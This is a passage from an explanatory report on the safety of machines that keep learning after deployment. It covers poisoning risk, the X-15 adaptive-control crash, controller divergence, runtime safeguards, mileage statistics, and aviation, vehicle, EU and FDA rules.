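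Poisoning means deliberately giving a learning machine misleading experience. A doctored sign can also fool a frozen model, but only while the sign is there, whereas a learning model can carry the effect into later situations. Anyone who controls what the machine sees, or the feedback it gets, can influence what it learns.

Averaging many examples limits the harm one bad example can do. If a category's prototype is the average of 99 examples, a bad one moves it only 1% of the way towards the attacker's choice. A machine that learns from a single example lacks this protection. But averaging also slows learning from legitimate examples, and a patient attacker can supply more than one bad example. Pooling data from a fleet dilutes any one machine's contribution, but a poisoned update that gets through reaches every machine. Developers can also restrict who may teach the machine, reject examples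 that are unusual for their category, and test each update on trusted data, though an attacker may still find a change that the tests don't cover.

### The X-15 accident

A machine that adjusts its own controls faces another danger, because each adjustment changes how it moves, and that movement is the data for the next adjustment. The classic case is the X-15, an American rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968.

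Its control surfaces had a strong effect in thick air and almost none at the edge of space. On the third X-15, a system called the MH-96 corrected for this automatically. It moved the surfaces according to

correction = gain × (rotation the pilot asked for − actual rotation)

and adjusted the gain in flight. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then kept that oscillation below a preset size. It had no neural network and adapted one gain for each direction of rotation.

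The MH-96 flew 65 times, and NASA considered it better than the fixed gains of the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. But its error signal was not always reliable. The system sometimes treated electrical noise as oscillation and lowered the gain when the pilot needed it. On two flights, large commands saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, so the system raised the gain too far. The control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the pilot briefly lost control of roll.

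On 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Warning lights came on, and the nose drifted off course near the top of the climb, but ground controllers kept telling Adams that he looked good. The aircraft began to spin at 10:34:01. After three turns it came out of the spin, upside down and diving. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

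Barshi and colleagues attribute the accident to a combination of failures. Managers hadn't required tests of the experiment under flight conditions, neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams to the problem, and he seems to have misread an instrument that had two modes. The researchers list the adaptive system as a contributing factor, but they conclude that its oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation. Adams was supposed to disengage the system when he changed to another control stick and apparently forgot.

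In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call the crash the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They assumed that the electrical fault removed 80% of the effect of one control surface, and their simulated MH-96 lost control much as the real one had. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same fault. They conclude that it would have completed every X-15 flight safely, but one simulated failure can't show that. They chose the size of the fault, and their simulated X-15 with the MH-96 never recovered from its spin, although the real one did.

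### Why adaptive controllers can diverge

The MH-96 was a rule of thumb, but later controllers that came with proofs of stability had a related flaw. Consider a simple one that tries to hold a machine still. It pushes back in proportion to the measured movement y, and it raises its gain k whenever it measures any movement:

push = −k × y

rate of change of k = y²

With a perfect sensor, the machine settles, y reaches zero and the gain k stops rising. But if mains electricity adds a hum of amplitude 0.1 to the sensor, too fast for the machine to follow, the average of y² is 0.005. Because a square is never negative, k keeps rising by about 0.005 every second. Every real machine has small delays and flexing parts that make it oscillate when the gain is high enough. If this one becomes unstable at a gain of 10, it will run well for about 33 minutes and then start to shake.

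In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed that the main adaptive algorithms of the time shared this weakness. The proofs behind these algorithms depended on the designer knowing the basic structure of the machine, with no unmodelled flexing or delay. They proved that without this assumption, a persistent disturbance or some regular commands could drive the gain up without limit. They concluded that engineers couldn't use these algorithms with confidence.

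The most direct remedy is a hard limit on the parameter. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, analyse a version that slows adaptation near the limit. Between an inner limit θ′ and an outer limit θ, they multiply any outward change in the parameter k by

(θ² − k²) ÷ (θ² − θ′²)

With limits of 8 and 9, a gain of 8.5 rises at about half its normal speed and a gain of 9 can't rise at all, so the machine that fails at a gain of 10 stays stable despite the hum.

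This works only if the designer can choose a limit high enough to control the machine in its worst condition and low enough to avoid exciting the parts that the model leaves out. Hussain and colleagues prove that the system then stays bounded, including on Rohrs's counterexample. Their proof covers one adapted parameter in a very simple machine and only some kinds of unmodelled behaviour. In a network with millions of weights, there is no comparably clear safe range for each weight.

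Actuator limits can also cause a controller to adapt incorrectly. If a control surface is already moving as fast as it can, the aircraft will lag behind its commands, and the adaptive rule may respond by increasing those commands further. Dydek and colleagues' controller therefore calculates how much of the error comes from the surface's limits and adapts only to the rest. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) tested a correction of this kind on a simulated hypersonic vehicle. The controller with the correction followed its commands, while a standard adaptive controller and a fixed one both gave unacceptable responses.

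### Safeguards while the machine runs

Limits on parameters suit small adaptive systems. Developers can also limit how much a learned network adds to a trusted one, as PARTS did. The limit should apply to the total change as well as to each update, since many small updates in the same direction can add up to a large change.

A second safeguard is a simple, verified controller that takes over when the learning one gets too close to danger. Engineers call this runtime assurance. For a car that has to stop before an obstacle, the monitor needs one formula:

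stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

A machine moving at 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, needs 3 + 22.5 = 25.5 metres to stop. If the gap to an obstacle shrinks to that distance plus a margin, a monitor hands control to a program that only brakes. As long as the sensors detect the obstacle, no error by the learning network can then cause this particular crash.

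The protection covers only dangers that engineers can put into a formula. A stopping-distance rule wouldn't have kept Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses. The backup also has to suit the machine's current condition, so a standard walking controller won't help a robot with a broken leg. The handover to the backup should also be automatic. On the X-15, the safeguard depended on Adams remembering to disengage the system during the most demanding minutes of the flight.

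Developers can also test an update silently. The machine runs the new weights beside the old ones on the same sensor data and logs what the new ones would have done, but only the old ones control it. For small networks like AdaptAV's, this adds almost no delay. But if the new weights would have turned left where the old ones went straight, the log can't show what would have happened after the turn. When the two versions disagree, someone also has to decide which was right. Rare events are the hardest to test. A car that meets one school bus a week will probably meet none during a day of silent running, so the test may not show how the new weights behave around them. Deciding how many such events are enough proof is a separate statistical problem.

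Rollback means keeping the old weights, which take little storage for a small network, and returning to them if the new ones do worse. The machine also has to restore its stored examples, or the next round of training may teach it the same mistake again. Rollback brings back whatever problem the learning was meant to solve. It also needs a fast trigger. In the X-15 crash, a person had little time to find the cause in the 17 seconds between the first violent oscillation and the breakup.

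### Frozen machines fail too

Stopping a machine from learning doesn't make it safe, as Behdin and colleagues point out, because the world changes around it. Their rusting pendulum is weak evidence for this, but AdaptAV is a better example. Its small detector could hardly recognise cars in unfamiliar surroundings until the cloud system retrained it. A review of launch-vehicle accidents between 1990 and 2002, cited by NASA (2015), found that better guidance, navigation and control might have helped in over 40% of the failures that began with some other malfunction. That figure covers improvements other than adaptation, and "might have" is a weak claim, but fixed controls clearly have drawbacks.

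The X-15 record doesn't show whether the adaptive system made flights safer or more dangerous. Of the 199 flights, 65 used it, so if the fatal accident had happened on a random flight, there would have been about a one-in-three chance of it being one of those.

For its Space Launch System rocket, NASA kept a fixed controller and added a simple adaptive part. This part strengthens the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude, and weakens the response when it detects unwanted vibration. In 2013, NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet, which flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. These tests are good evidence for adjusting a few parameters whose effects engineers can analyse in advance.

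The evidence is more mixed for learning that changes a network's weights, even within a single study. Hu and colleagues' model succeeded 57% of the time before it learned anything on the job. Their best recipe raised that to 81%, but supervised training lowered it to 30% and training without LoRA lowered it to 7%. Behdin and colleagues quote Lyft's researchers as saying that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Lyft could run live comparisons for a month before deciding to trust its own, but the operator of a single robot that retrains itself overnight has to decide by morning.

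## How can a system that changes itself be shown to be safe, and what do the rules allow?

The developer of a frozen model can collect safety evidence over months, from tests and from millions of miles or hours of use. After a machine retrains itself, that evidence applies to its old weights. The operator needs evidence about the new weights, and may have only until morning to decide whether to trust them.

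### How many miles are enough?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. Their benchmark was the US death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the chance of a death on any one mile is r, the chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

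To claim a rate below the benchmark with 95% confidence, a developer needs a record so good that a system at the benchmark would match it no more than 5% of the time. That means

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = 3.0 ÷ r

and with r at 1.09 per 100 million, n is about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles, and with two deaths to about 578 million. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, and not just as safe, takes around 11 billion miles.

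Waymo reports that by 2026 its cars had driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Even if nobody had died, that would only show a rate below 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which isn't quite low enough to meet the benchmark. But people have died in crashes that involved Waymo's cars, such as one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car ran into a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The benchmark counts every death regardless of who caused it, so a strict comparison has to include such crashes.

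Waymo therefore bases its safety claim mostly on injuries, which are far more common than deaths and so provide evidence sooner. In a 2025 study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared 56.7 million of Waymo's miles with human driving in the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. That is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers in those places, although applying the result to deaths is an assumption.

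### When every car is different

These calculations treat the whole fleet as one driver, which is reasonable when every car runs the same software. If each car changes its own weights, miles driven by one car no longer test the software in another.

Suppose a company has 3,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day. The table gives the time needed to show with 95% confidence that the cars beat each of three human-driver benchmarks from the RAND study, if none of the events that benchmark counts occurs.

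| Benchmark, per 100 million miles | Miles needed | 3,000 identical cars | One car alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 20 months | 5,000 years |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 9 days | 71 years |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 4 days | 29 years |

A car that updates its weights every night also starts again every morning, with at most 150 miles on each version.

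A supporter of on-board learning could fairly reply that frozen fleets have the same problem. Developers release new software every few weeks, and no single version gets anywhere near 275 million miles. Waymo's August 2025 version had the school bus fault, and millions of miles driven by earlier versions gave no warning of it. Claims about deaths always depend partly on trust in how the developer builds and checks its releases. But 3,000 identical cars can test each release against the injury benchmark in nine days, which a car with its own weights can't do in its lifetime.

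The fleet's miles don't become worthless when the weights diverge. If all the cars learn by the same procedure, the miles still measure the average risk that the procedure produces. The trouble is that an average can hide a few bad cars. Suppose that learning goes well in 2,970 of the 3,000 cars, which then cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and goes badly in the other 30, which cause 50. The fleet's average is

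0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 50 ≈ 1.0

which beats the human benchmark, while the 30 bad cars are about 46 times as dangerous as an ordinary driver. And the average describes the past. If the cars keep learning, next year's 30 could be 300.

### Can old evidence carry over?

One reply is that if the designer limits how far the weights can move, the new network should behave much like the old one, so the miles driven with the old one should still be some evidence that the new one is safe.

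Limits on the weights themselves turn out to guarantee very little. Suppose a network has ten layers, each of which can at most double the strength of a signal, and learning may change each layer by no more than 1% of that. The largest possible change in the output, as a multiple of the input's strength, is

2¹⁰ × (1.01¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 107

The actual change would normally be tiny, but a safety argument that relies on the limit has to assume the worst case the limit allows, and here the limit is too loose to rule out any outcome.

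It works better to limit the difference in behaviour. Suppose the developer runs the old and new weights side by side and finds that they choose differently once every 10,000 miles. Then

new death rate ≤ old death rate + (differences per mile × chance that a difference kills)

To keep the increase below a tenth of the human rate, the chance that a difference causes a death has to be less than about 1 in 92,000. By the same arithmetic as before, the developer can show this by simulating about 275,000 of these differences without a death. A data centre could run that many if the simulator is realistic enough, but a car on its own would meet only one such difference every 67 days. So evidence can carry over from one version to the next, but the work this takes suits a server much better than the car.

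For small controllers, engineers can sometimes certify in advance everything the machine might learn to do. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) describes a simulated 1.5-kilogram drone with a library of 81 controller settings. Each setting combines one of three options for each of the three directions of movement with one of three options for turning. A network trained by reinforcement learning chooses among the settings as the drone flies. The researchers certify the settings as a group, because a drone can become unstable by switching between two settings that are each stable alone. The certificate holds whichever settings the network picks, so in principle the drone could keep retraining the network without losing the proof.

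The proof is about a model of the drone, though, and assumes that the drone starts within 5 centimetres of its path to each side and 3 centimetres vertically, and that its mass and balance match the model. The researchers treat wind and delayed sensor readings as tests beyond that model. The certificate also would not cover a drone with a cut propeller, and none of the 81 settings was designed for one.

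The other reply is to put a verified layer around the network, such as the emergency braking monitor described earlier, so that what the network learns matters less. If this layer reliably prevents 90% of the deaths the network would otherwise cause, the network alone may be ten times worse than the benchmark, and 27.5 million miles are enough to test it. That helps a fleet a lot, but a single car driving 150 miles a day would still need about 500 years. The 90% figure also needs its own evidence.

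Engineers could instead try to verify the network itself. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that no finite set of tests can show that a network is correct for every possible input, so aviation researchers look for mathematical proofs or for designs that limit the effects of the network's errors. An early proof tool called Reluplex established ten properties of the first neural networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but each of those networks had only 300 units. Such a proof also applies to only one exact set of weights, so a machine that learned on board would need a new proof after every update. This may be practical for a network with a few hundred units, but today's driving models are far too big.

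### What aviation regulators allow

Aviation regulators approve a design before it flies, and they have written more about learning machines than regulators in any other field of transport. The FAA says it isn't possible to qualify each version of a learning AI, so the safety argument has to address the learning itself.

The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for learned AI, which stays fixed in use, but it says engineers need new methods to show compliance. One reason is that engineers normally trace every line of software back to a requirement for the aircraft, and nobody can do that with thousands of weights. A company may record data in flight and retrain the model on the ground, but every new version needs its own safety assurance, which limits how often the company can update the model.

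Learning AI has to meet a harder test. The FAA warns that a learning system may pick up inaccurate lessons, or lessons that don't generalise, and gradually lose the safety it had when it was approved. It gives two options, building assurance into the system's operating environment or into the learning process. A verified outer layer is an example of the first, and the drone's 81 certified settings are an example of the second. The FAA treats learning systems as a research topic and expects they may need new regulations, perhaps with constant monitoring or repeated certification.

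The FAA's roadmap is a plan, so it neither permits nor bans anything. It suggests that learning systems might start in experimental aircraft and small drones, where society accepts more risk. The FAA wants companies to gain experience with AI there before they move to passenger flights.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, to models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. The paper excludes online learning, reinforcement learning, and advanced automation, in which the machine acts without a person's full oversight. It is early guidance, not law, so it doesn't ban these systems, but it offers no accepted method for certifying an aircraft that learns in flight.

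EASA then began to turn the guidance into rules with NPA 2025-07, a November 2025 proposal for detailed requirements for AI in aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, quotes the agency as saying that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". EASA describes this as its position "at this stage". Learning happens offline, and companies introduce updated models through controlled, documented changes. They monitor systems in service for signs of declining performance.

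The proposal comes closest of all these aviation texts to an outright ban, but it isn't in force. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026 and EASA still had to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to each part of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and asked for comments by 12 August. EASA (2026) says that this version adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic) and advanced automation. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily open the way for machines that learn in flight, because developers can train a policy by trial and reward in a simulator and then freeze it, as they did with the A1 walking robot. EASA's announcement of Issue 03 doesn't mention learning during operation.

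Industry has also left out online learning for now. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, has worked since 2019 on a standard for machine learning in aircraft. In 2021 the committee said that online learning was within its remit, but that it would not consider it until it had published its first standard (GlobalSpec, 2021). According to the slides for SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft covers only supervised learning done offline, to limit risk. A first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 and to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in a second issue.

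| Text | Status | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Plan, not binding | Research topic, may need new rules |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, March 2024 | Outside its scope |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, awaiting EASA's responses | Not permitted "at this stage" |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Draft, June 2026 | Not among the announced additions |
| SAE and EUROCAE draft standard | Draft, August 2025 | Excluded from the first issue |

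Frozen networks face strict limits too. Aviation engineers grade each component by what its failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). In Issue 02, EASA says it will at first accept supervised learning only in components at level C or lower, and unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, only at level D. The draft industry standard also covers nothing above level C. A network whose failure could destroy an airliner therefore has no accepted path to approval under these documents, even if its weights never change.

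The documents are less clear about machines that adapt with fixed weights. Neural-Fly's network never changes in flight, but its 12 coefficients do. The FAA distinguishes an algorithm that the designer directly controls from one that adapts where it operates, and Neural-Fly has features of both. Aircraft have for decades used simple estimators such as Kalman filters, which also update values in flight but are not usually called learning AI. A company with a controller like Neural-Fly would probably have to argue its case with the regulator, and its strongest argument would be that engineers can analyse the effect of 12 bounded numbers in advance.

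### Road vehicles

The rules for cars focus more on changes to the vehicle than on how its software was produced. In Europe, Japan and many other places, a manufacturer must get each type of vehicle approved before selling it, and every car it sells must match the approved type. If the manufacturer changes the type, it must tell the approval authority, which decides whether the approval still holds.

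UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, requires car manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. A manufacturer has to identify every software version on its cars, check whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and get the approval extended if it does. If an update fails, the car must be able to return to its previous software version or a safe state.

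Regulation 156 doesn't ban learning on board, but it was written for updates that the manufacturer prepares and sends out. It defines software as digital data and instructions, which would include a network's weights. This causes little difficulty for a voice assistant that learns its owner's accent, because the car's approval doesn't depend on it. But if 3,000 cars each retrained their driving network every night, they would create about 1.1 million versions a year, and the manufacturer would have to identify each one and show that it still matched the approved type. If an authority insisted on seeing each change first, the cars in practice couldn't learn on board.

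In June 2026, UN member countries adopted two regulations for automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries that use other systems, such as the United States, which must write it into its own law before it takes effect there. Both require manufacturers to have a safety case and an audited safety management system, and both rely on tests and on monitoring once the cars are in use. The EU also approves fully automated vehicles by type, under Regulation 2022/1426, which it amended in 2026.

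In theory, a manufacturer could make a safety case for a learning procedure, and not just for one set of weights. It would have to show that every network the procedure could produce is acceptable, or that the car reliably rejects the ones that aren't. Nobody has shown this for a network that drives a car in traffic. Monitoring cars in service would also be harder, because an incident in one car would no longer be evidence of a fault in the others.

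In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards without needing federal approval, and NHTSA acts afterwards if it finds a defect. This system doesn't require federal approval for new weights either, whether they were produced in a data centre or in the car. The company is still responsible for what the car does, and states can add their own conditions.

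Recalls would become difficult, though. When Waymo found its school bus fault, it could identify the software version and the 3,067 cars that ran it, and install one fix on all of them. If each car had learned its own way of responding to school buses, Waymo would have had to test 3,067 networks to find the faulty ones, and one fix might not have worked for them all.

### Weapons that change through learning

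US defence policy requires autonomous weapons to be tested again if they change after their initial operational tests. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires the new tests to check that critical safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, says in its primer on the policy that these changes include those that machine learning makes to a weapon's operating state. The military has to confirm that the weapon is still safe and operates as intended. This doesn't ban weapons that learn, but it removes most of the advantage of learning in the field, because a drone that taught itself a new way to find targets during a mission would need testing before it used what it had learned.

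### Approving changes before they happen

Two other sets of rules let a developer get some changes approved in advance. One is the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024 and deals directly with high-risk systems that keep learning after sale.

Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs become its later training data, as when a car trains on its own guesses about dirty stop signs. Developers must remove the risk that biased outputs distort what the system learns next, or reduce it as far as possible. Under Article 43, a developer who substantially modifies a high-risk system must repeat the assessment that allowed it onto the market. But if a system keeps learning, changes that the developer specified at the first assessment and described in the technical documents don't count as substantial modifications, so they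 don't require a new assessment.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as software that screens job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

They will also reach cars and aircraft only indirectly. The Act leaves both to their own approval laws, but requires the EU to take the technical requirements in Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III into account when it writes new rules under those laws. EASA describes its 2025 proposal as a response to these requirements. They include Article 15's duty to control feedback loops, so that duty carries over into aviation and vehicle law. The permission for changes agreed in advance doesn't carry over, because it is in Article 43, which belongs to a later section. The EU could still add a similar permission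 to its vehicle rules, but the Act doesn't require it to.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has gone further. In 2022, Congress gave it the power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need to apply again. The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

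1. A description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol that sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, including the results the new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol deals with those risks.

The guidance allows both automatic and manual changes, and it allows devices to differ from one another as they adapt to a particular hospital or patient. In principle, then, a device could learn on board under such a plan. The FDA expects manufacturers to limit a plan to specific changes that they can verify, and the device must keep its intended use. For example, a heart monitor could become better at detecting an irregular rhythm, but it couldn't start diagnosing pneumonia.

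A household robot shows what such a plan might involve for a machine that moves. Suppose that the robot may retrain only the last layer of the network that controls its grip, and may change the force by no more than 10%. Each night, it tests the new weights on simulated versions of household objects and keeps them only if it drops none. If the true chance of dropping an object is 1%, the chance of getting through 299 objects without a drop is

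0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 5%

A test in which the new weights drop none of 299 objects shows, with 95% confidence, that they drop fewer than 1% of similar objects.

That level of confidence is reasonable for one release, but the robot is tested every night. If every night's weights dropped 1% of objects, about 18 versions a year would still pass. Testing with 688 objects cuts each version's chance of passing to 0.1%, so roughly one bad version would pass every three years. The test also becomes less reliable with use. If the robot keeps only the versions that do well on the same 688 objects, it gradually becomes good at those objects in particular, so someone has to supply new ones. A manufacturer that approves a few releases a year has the same problems on a much smaller scale.

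The bigger problem is that a plan can cover only changes that somebody foresaw. A plan could cover changes in grip force, because engineers know roughly how it will vary and how much variation is safe. But a designer can often handle changes like that by adjusting a few coefficients and leaving the weights alone. The robot with the broken leg needs to learn on board because nobody foresaw how it would have to walk, so its manufacturer couldn't have listed the new gait in a plan or tested it beforehand.

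The plan could limit where the robot learns without limiting what it learns. For example, it could let the robot try any gait at low speed, as long as its sensors detect no people nearby. This is the FAA's first option, in which the safety assurance comes from the surroundings. In the collapsed tunnel, the robot is the main thing at risk, so a regulator could reasonably accept a few falls as enough evidence. After the robot limps out, its owner can restore the old weights before it works near people again.

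## Do customers want a machine that already knows the job?

If a robot is trapped in a tunnel, its owner can accept a few falls while it learns to limp. A taxi passenger can't accept a car that learns by making mistakes, and a warehouse manager who buys a robot expects it to lift boxes the week it arrives.

Customers may want a machine to be competent on its first day, to fit a particular site or person, or to improve over the years. People often call all three "learning", but a machine can offer any one without the others.

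### Why buyers need competence on delivery

A passenger who takes one ride gains nothing from what the car learns on it. Later passengers benefit, but the risk falls on this passenger and on pedestrians who never chose to be near the car.

The risk adds up if every car learns alone. Suppose a new car makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 trips, and the rate halves with every 1,000 trips of experience. Over its life, the car will make about

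0.001 × 1,000 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.4

serious mistakes. A fleet of 3,000 such cars would make about 4,300. If the cars pooled their experience perfectly, the whole fleet would make 1.4, and if the developer did the learning in simulation, the mistakes would hurt nobody. This assumes that all the cars have the same lessons to learn, which isn't true of, say, the layout of one customer's awkward loading bay.

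A fleet operator has other reasons to want a finished machine. Staff who work among 40 robots get used to how closely a robot passes them and when it stops, and they expect every robot to do the same. When one breaks, a spare has to take over its route that day. If each robot has learned separately, staff have to learn how each one behaves, and the spare lacks what the broken robot had learned. The operator can avoid both problems by giving every robot the same new weights, so the need for uniformity is a reason to avoid separate learning in each machine, but not to avoid fleet updates.

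Warranties and liability also depend on a known product. Suppose a customer's night shift teaches a robot to handle paper cups, and two weeks later it starts dropping glass bottles because the new lesson has overwritten the old one. The manufacturer can show that the robot held bottles well with the weights it shipped with, but the customer can reply that the manufacturer designed the learning. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, helps the customer because it requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it was defective. A manufacturer may therefore be liable for lessons it never saw, and it will probably charge for that risk or limit what customers can teach.

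### Can developers make the skills beforehand?

This matters only if developers can finish a machine before they deliver it. Kyle Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that they soon will be able to, because robots will develop the way language models did.

Vedder divides the history of language models into stages. Researchers first trained them to predict the next word in huge amounts of web text, then selected better text and paid people to write expert examples. Since 2024 they have also used reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answer to a whole problem. Vedder thinks this last stage fixed a weakness of imitation. A model that only imitates learns to guess confidently, because a confident guess usually looks more like the right answer than an admission of doubt. It also learns only by observation, so it has no pressure to learn what causes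 what. Reinforcement learning scores the outcome, so a confident wrong guess lowers the model's score.

Vedder says robots are still between the first two stages. They have nothing like the web to learn from, so laboratories collect demonstrations and have people correct the robots mid-task, as HIL-SERL's operators did with a 3D mouse. Vedder calls it "prima facie untenable" for people to do this for every new task. The alternative is to copy real scenes into a conventional simulator, train a policy there by trial and reward, and put it on the real robot. There are also early signs of general competence. Vedder says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which trained partly on first-person video and recordings of remotely operated robots, has controlled robots on basic tasks it hadn't specifically trained for.

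This is a forecast, and Vedder presents reinforcement learning for robots as the problem that researchers still have to solve. The comparison with language models also allows for more learning after delivery than buyers might expect. Cursor, for example, keeps retraining its coding agent on users' reactions. If robots are trained the same way, they may arrive competent and still improve from use, with the training done on servers.

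An AI agent can now do much of the work Vedder describes. In *Cléo*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note that a large model reasons too slowly to directly control a robot that has to react. Their agent, also called Cléo, instead does the job of a robot development team. It builds a simulated environment, generates data there, trains a policy, and repeats the process until a policy works on the real robot, without anyone demonstrating the task. The slow reasoning happens during development, so the robot runs only the fast policy.

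Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting policies as fast, agile, reactive, precise and forceful, on tasks that range from quick reactions to coordinating several arms. Success rates from similar projects give a better idea of how reliable such skills are. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to develop robot programs and then tested them without the model. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026), a two-armed robot with three cameras ran each of eight tasks 30 times and succeeded 92.1% of the time. That is impressive for software a model wrote in advance, but at that rate a robot that makes 500 attempts in a shift would fail about 40 times.

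Policies trained only in simulation have done less well in two other projects. *Demo2Skill* (2026) starts with video that a person films from their own viewpoint. The system rebuilds the scene in simulation, generates robot movements there and keeps the successful ones. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned π0.5, the model that PARTS kept frozen, on 500 simulated runs.

*RIFT* (2026) tests a more automatic method, in which an agent builds a working simulation from a single image. The researchers trained π0.5 in simulated versions of two real cabinets, then had a two-armed robot open a drawer, open a hinged door and close another drawer. They also trained a version of π0.5 in scenes that a person had refined.

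| Project | What the robot did | Training | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo2Skill | Pick and place | Simulation, from human video | 8 of 11 |
| Demo2Skill | Two-handed task | Simulation, from human video | 5 of 11 |
| Demo2Skill | Turning an object in the hand | Simulation, from human video | 6 of 11 |
| RIFT | Cabinets | No extra training | 0 of 30 |
| RIFT | Cabinets | Simulation an agent built | 5 of 30 |
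| RIFT | Cabinets | Simulation a person refined | 9 of 30 |

These tests are small. Eight successes in 11 trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 94%, and the difference between 5 and 9 successes in RIFT could be chance. But no customer would accept a robot that fails to open a drawer five times out of six. It probably fails partly because a photo of a cabinet doesn't show how stiffly the drawer slides.

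Other developers report better transfer. *SimScale* (2026) trained policies in simulation from one human demonstration, with no real-world data, and the policies could handle a variety of real objects. World Labs goes further in *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026), claiming that policies trained entirely in simulation now transfer directly across different robots and tasks "for the first time". Whether this is a first depends on how much the transfer across tasks matters, since RAPTOR's simulation-trained network had already flown ten different quadrotors. World Labs also reports that simulated tests can predict which policy will do better on real hardware and where it will fail. This may matter more to buyers than the training, because a developer could use such tests to reject a bad policy before delivery.

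Jin (2026), in *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, disagrees with Vedder and wants the field to move from pretraining to what the talk calls "experience-scaling". Jin still grants, in the written version of the talk, that recent progress makes betting on pretraining reasonable. The results so far partly support both sides. Simulation can teach a robot a new skill, but the final improvement often comes from real practice, as it did for PARTS on the cable task.

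But customers don't have to put up with that practice, because a developer can do it in its own laboratory. AgiBot's 96 robots gathered their experience before anyone outside the company had to depend on the result. Practising at the customer's site is useful only for what the laboratory can't reproduce.

### Buyers whose work keeps changing

A factory that makes parts to order may have new work every few days. If a robot takes one working day to set up for a two-day job, setup takes half as long as the job. If setup takes ten minutes, it takes about 1% as long.

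Reimagine Robotics, a startup in London and Sydney, sells robots that customers can teach on the job. The Robot Report's *Reimagine Robotics emerges from stealth with robots that 'learn on the job'* (2026) describes how a worker shows the robot a task, watches it try, and corrects it on the spot. One customer, a made-to-order plastics business, uses the robots to tend 3D printers overnight, removing print beds, operating latches and pressing controls. The customer's own team then taught them to wash, cure and dry the parts. At a second site, three robots take apart used hard drives to recover valuable materials.

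The company says that on the hard-drive project it cut the time to prototype and test a new behaviour from about a day to about ten minutes. Getting the robot to do it reliably all night may take much longer. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that 'learn on the job'* (2026) attributes its account of the launch to a media release, and neither article gives a success rate.

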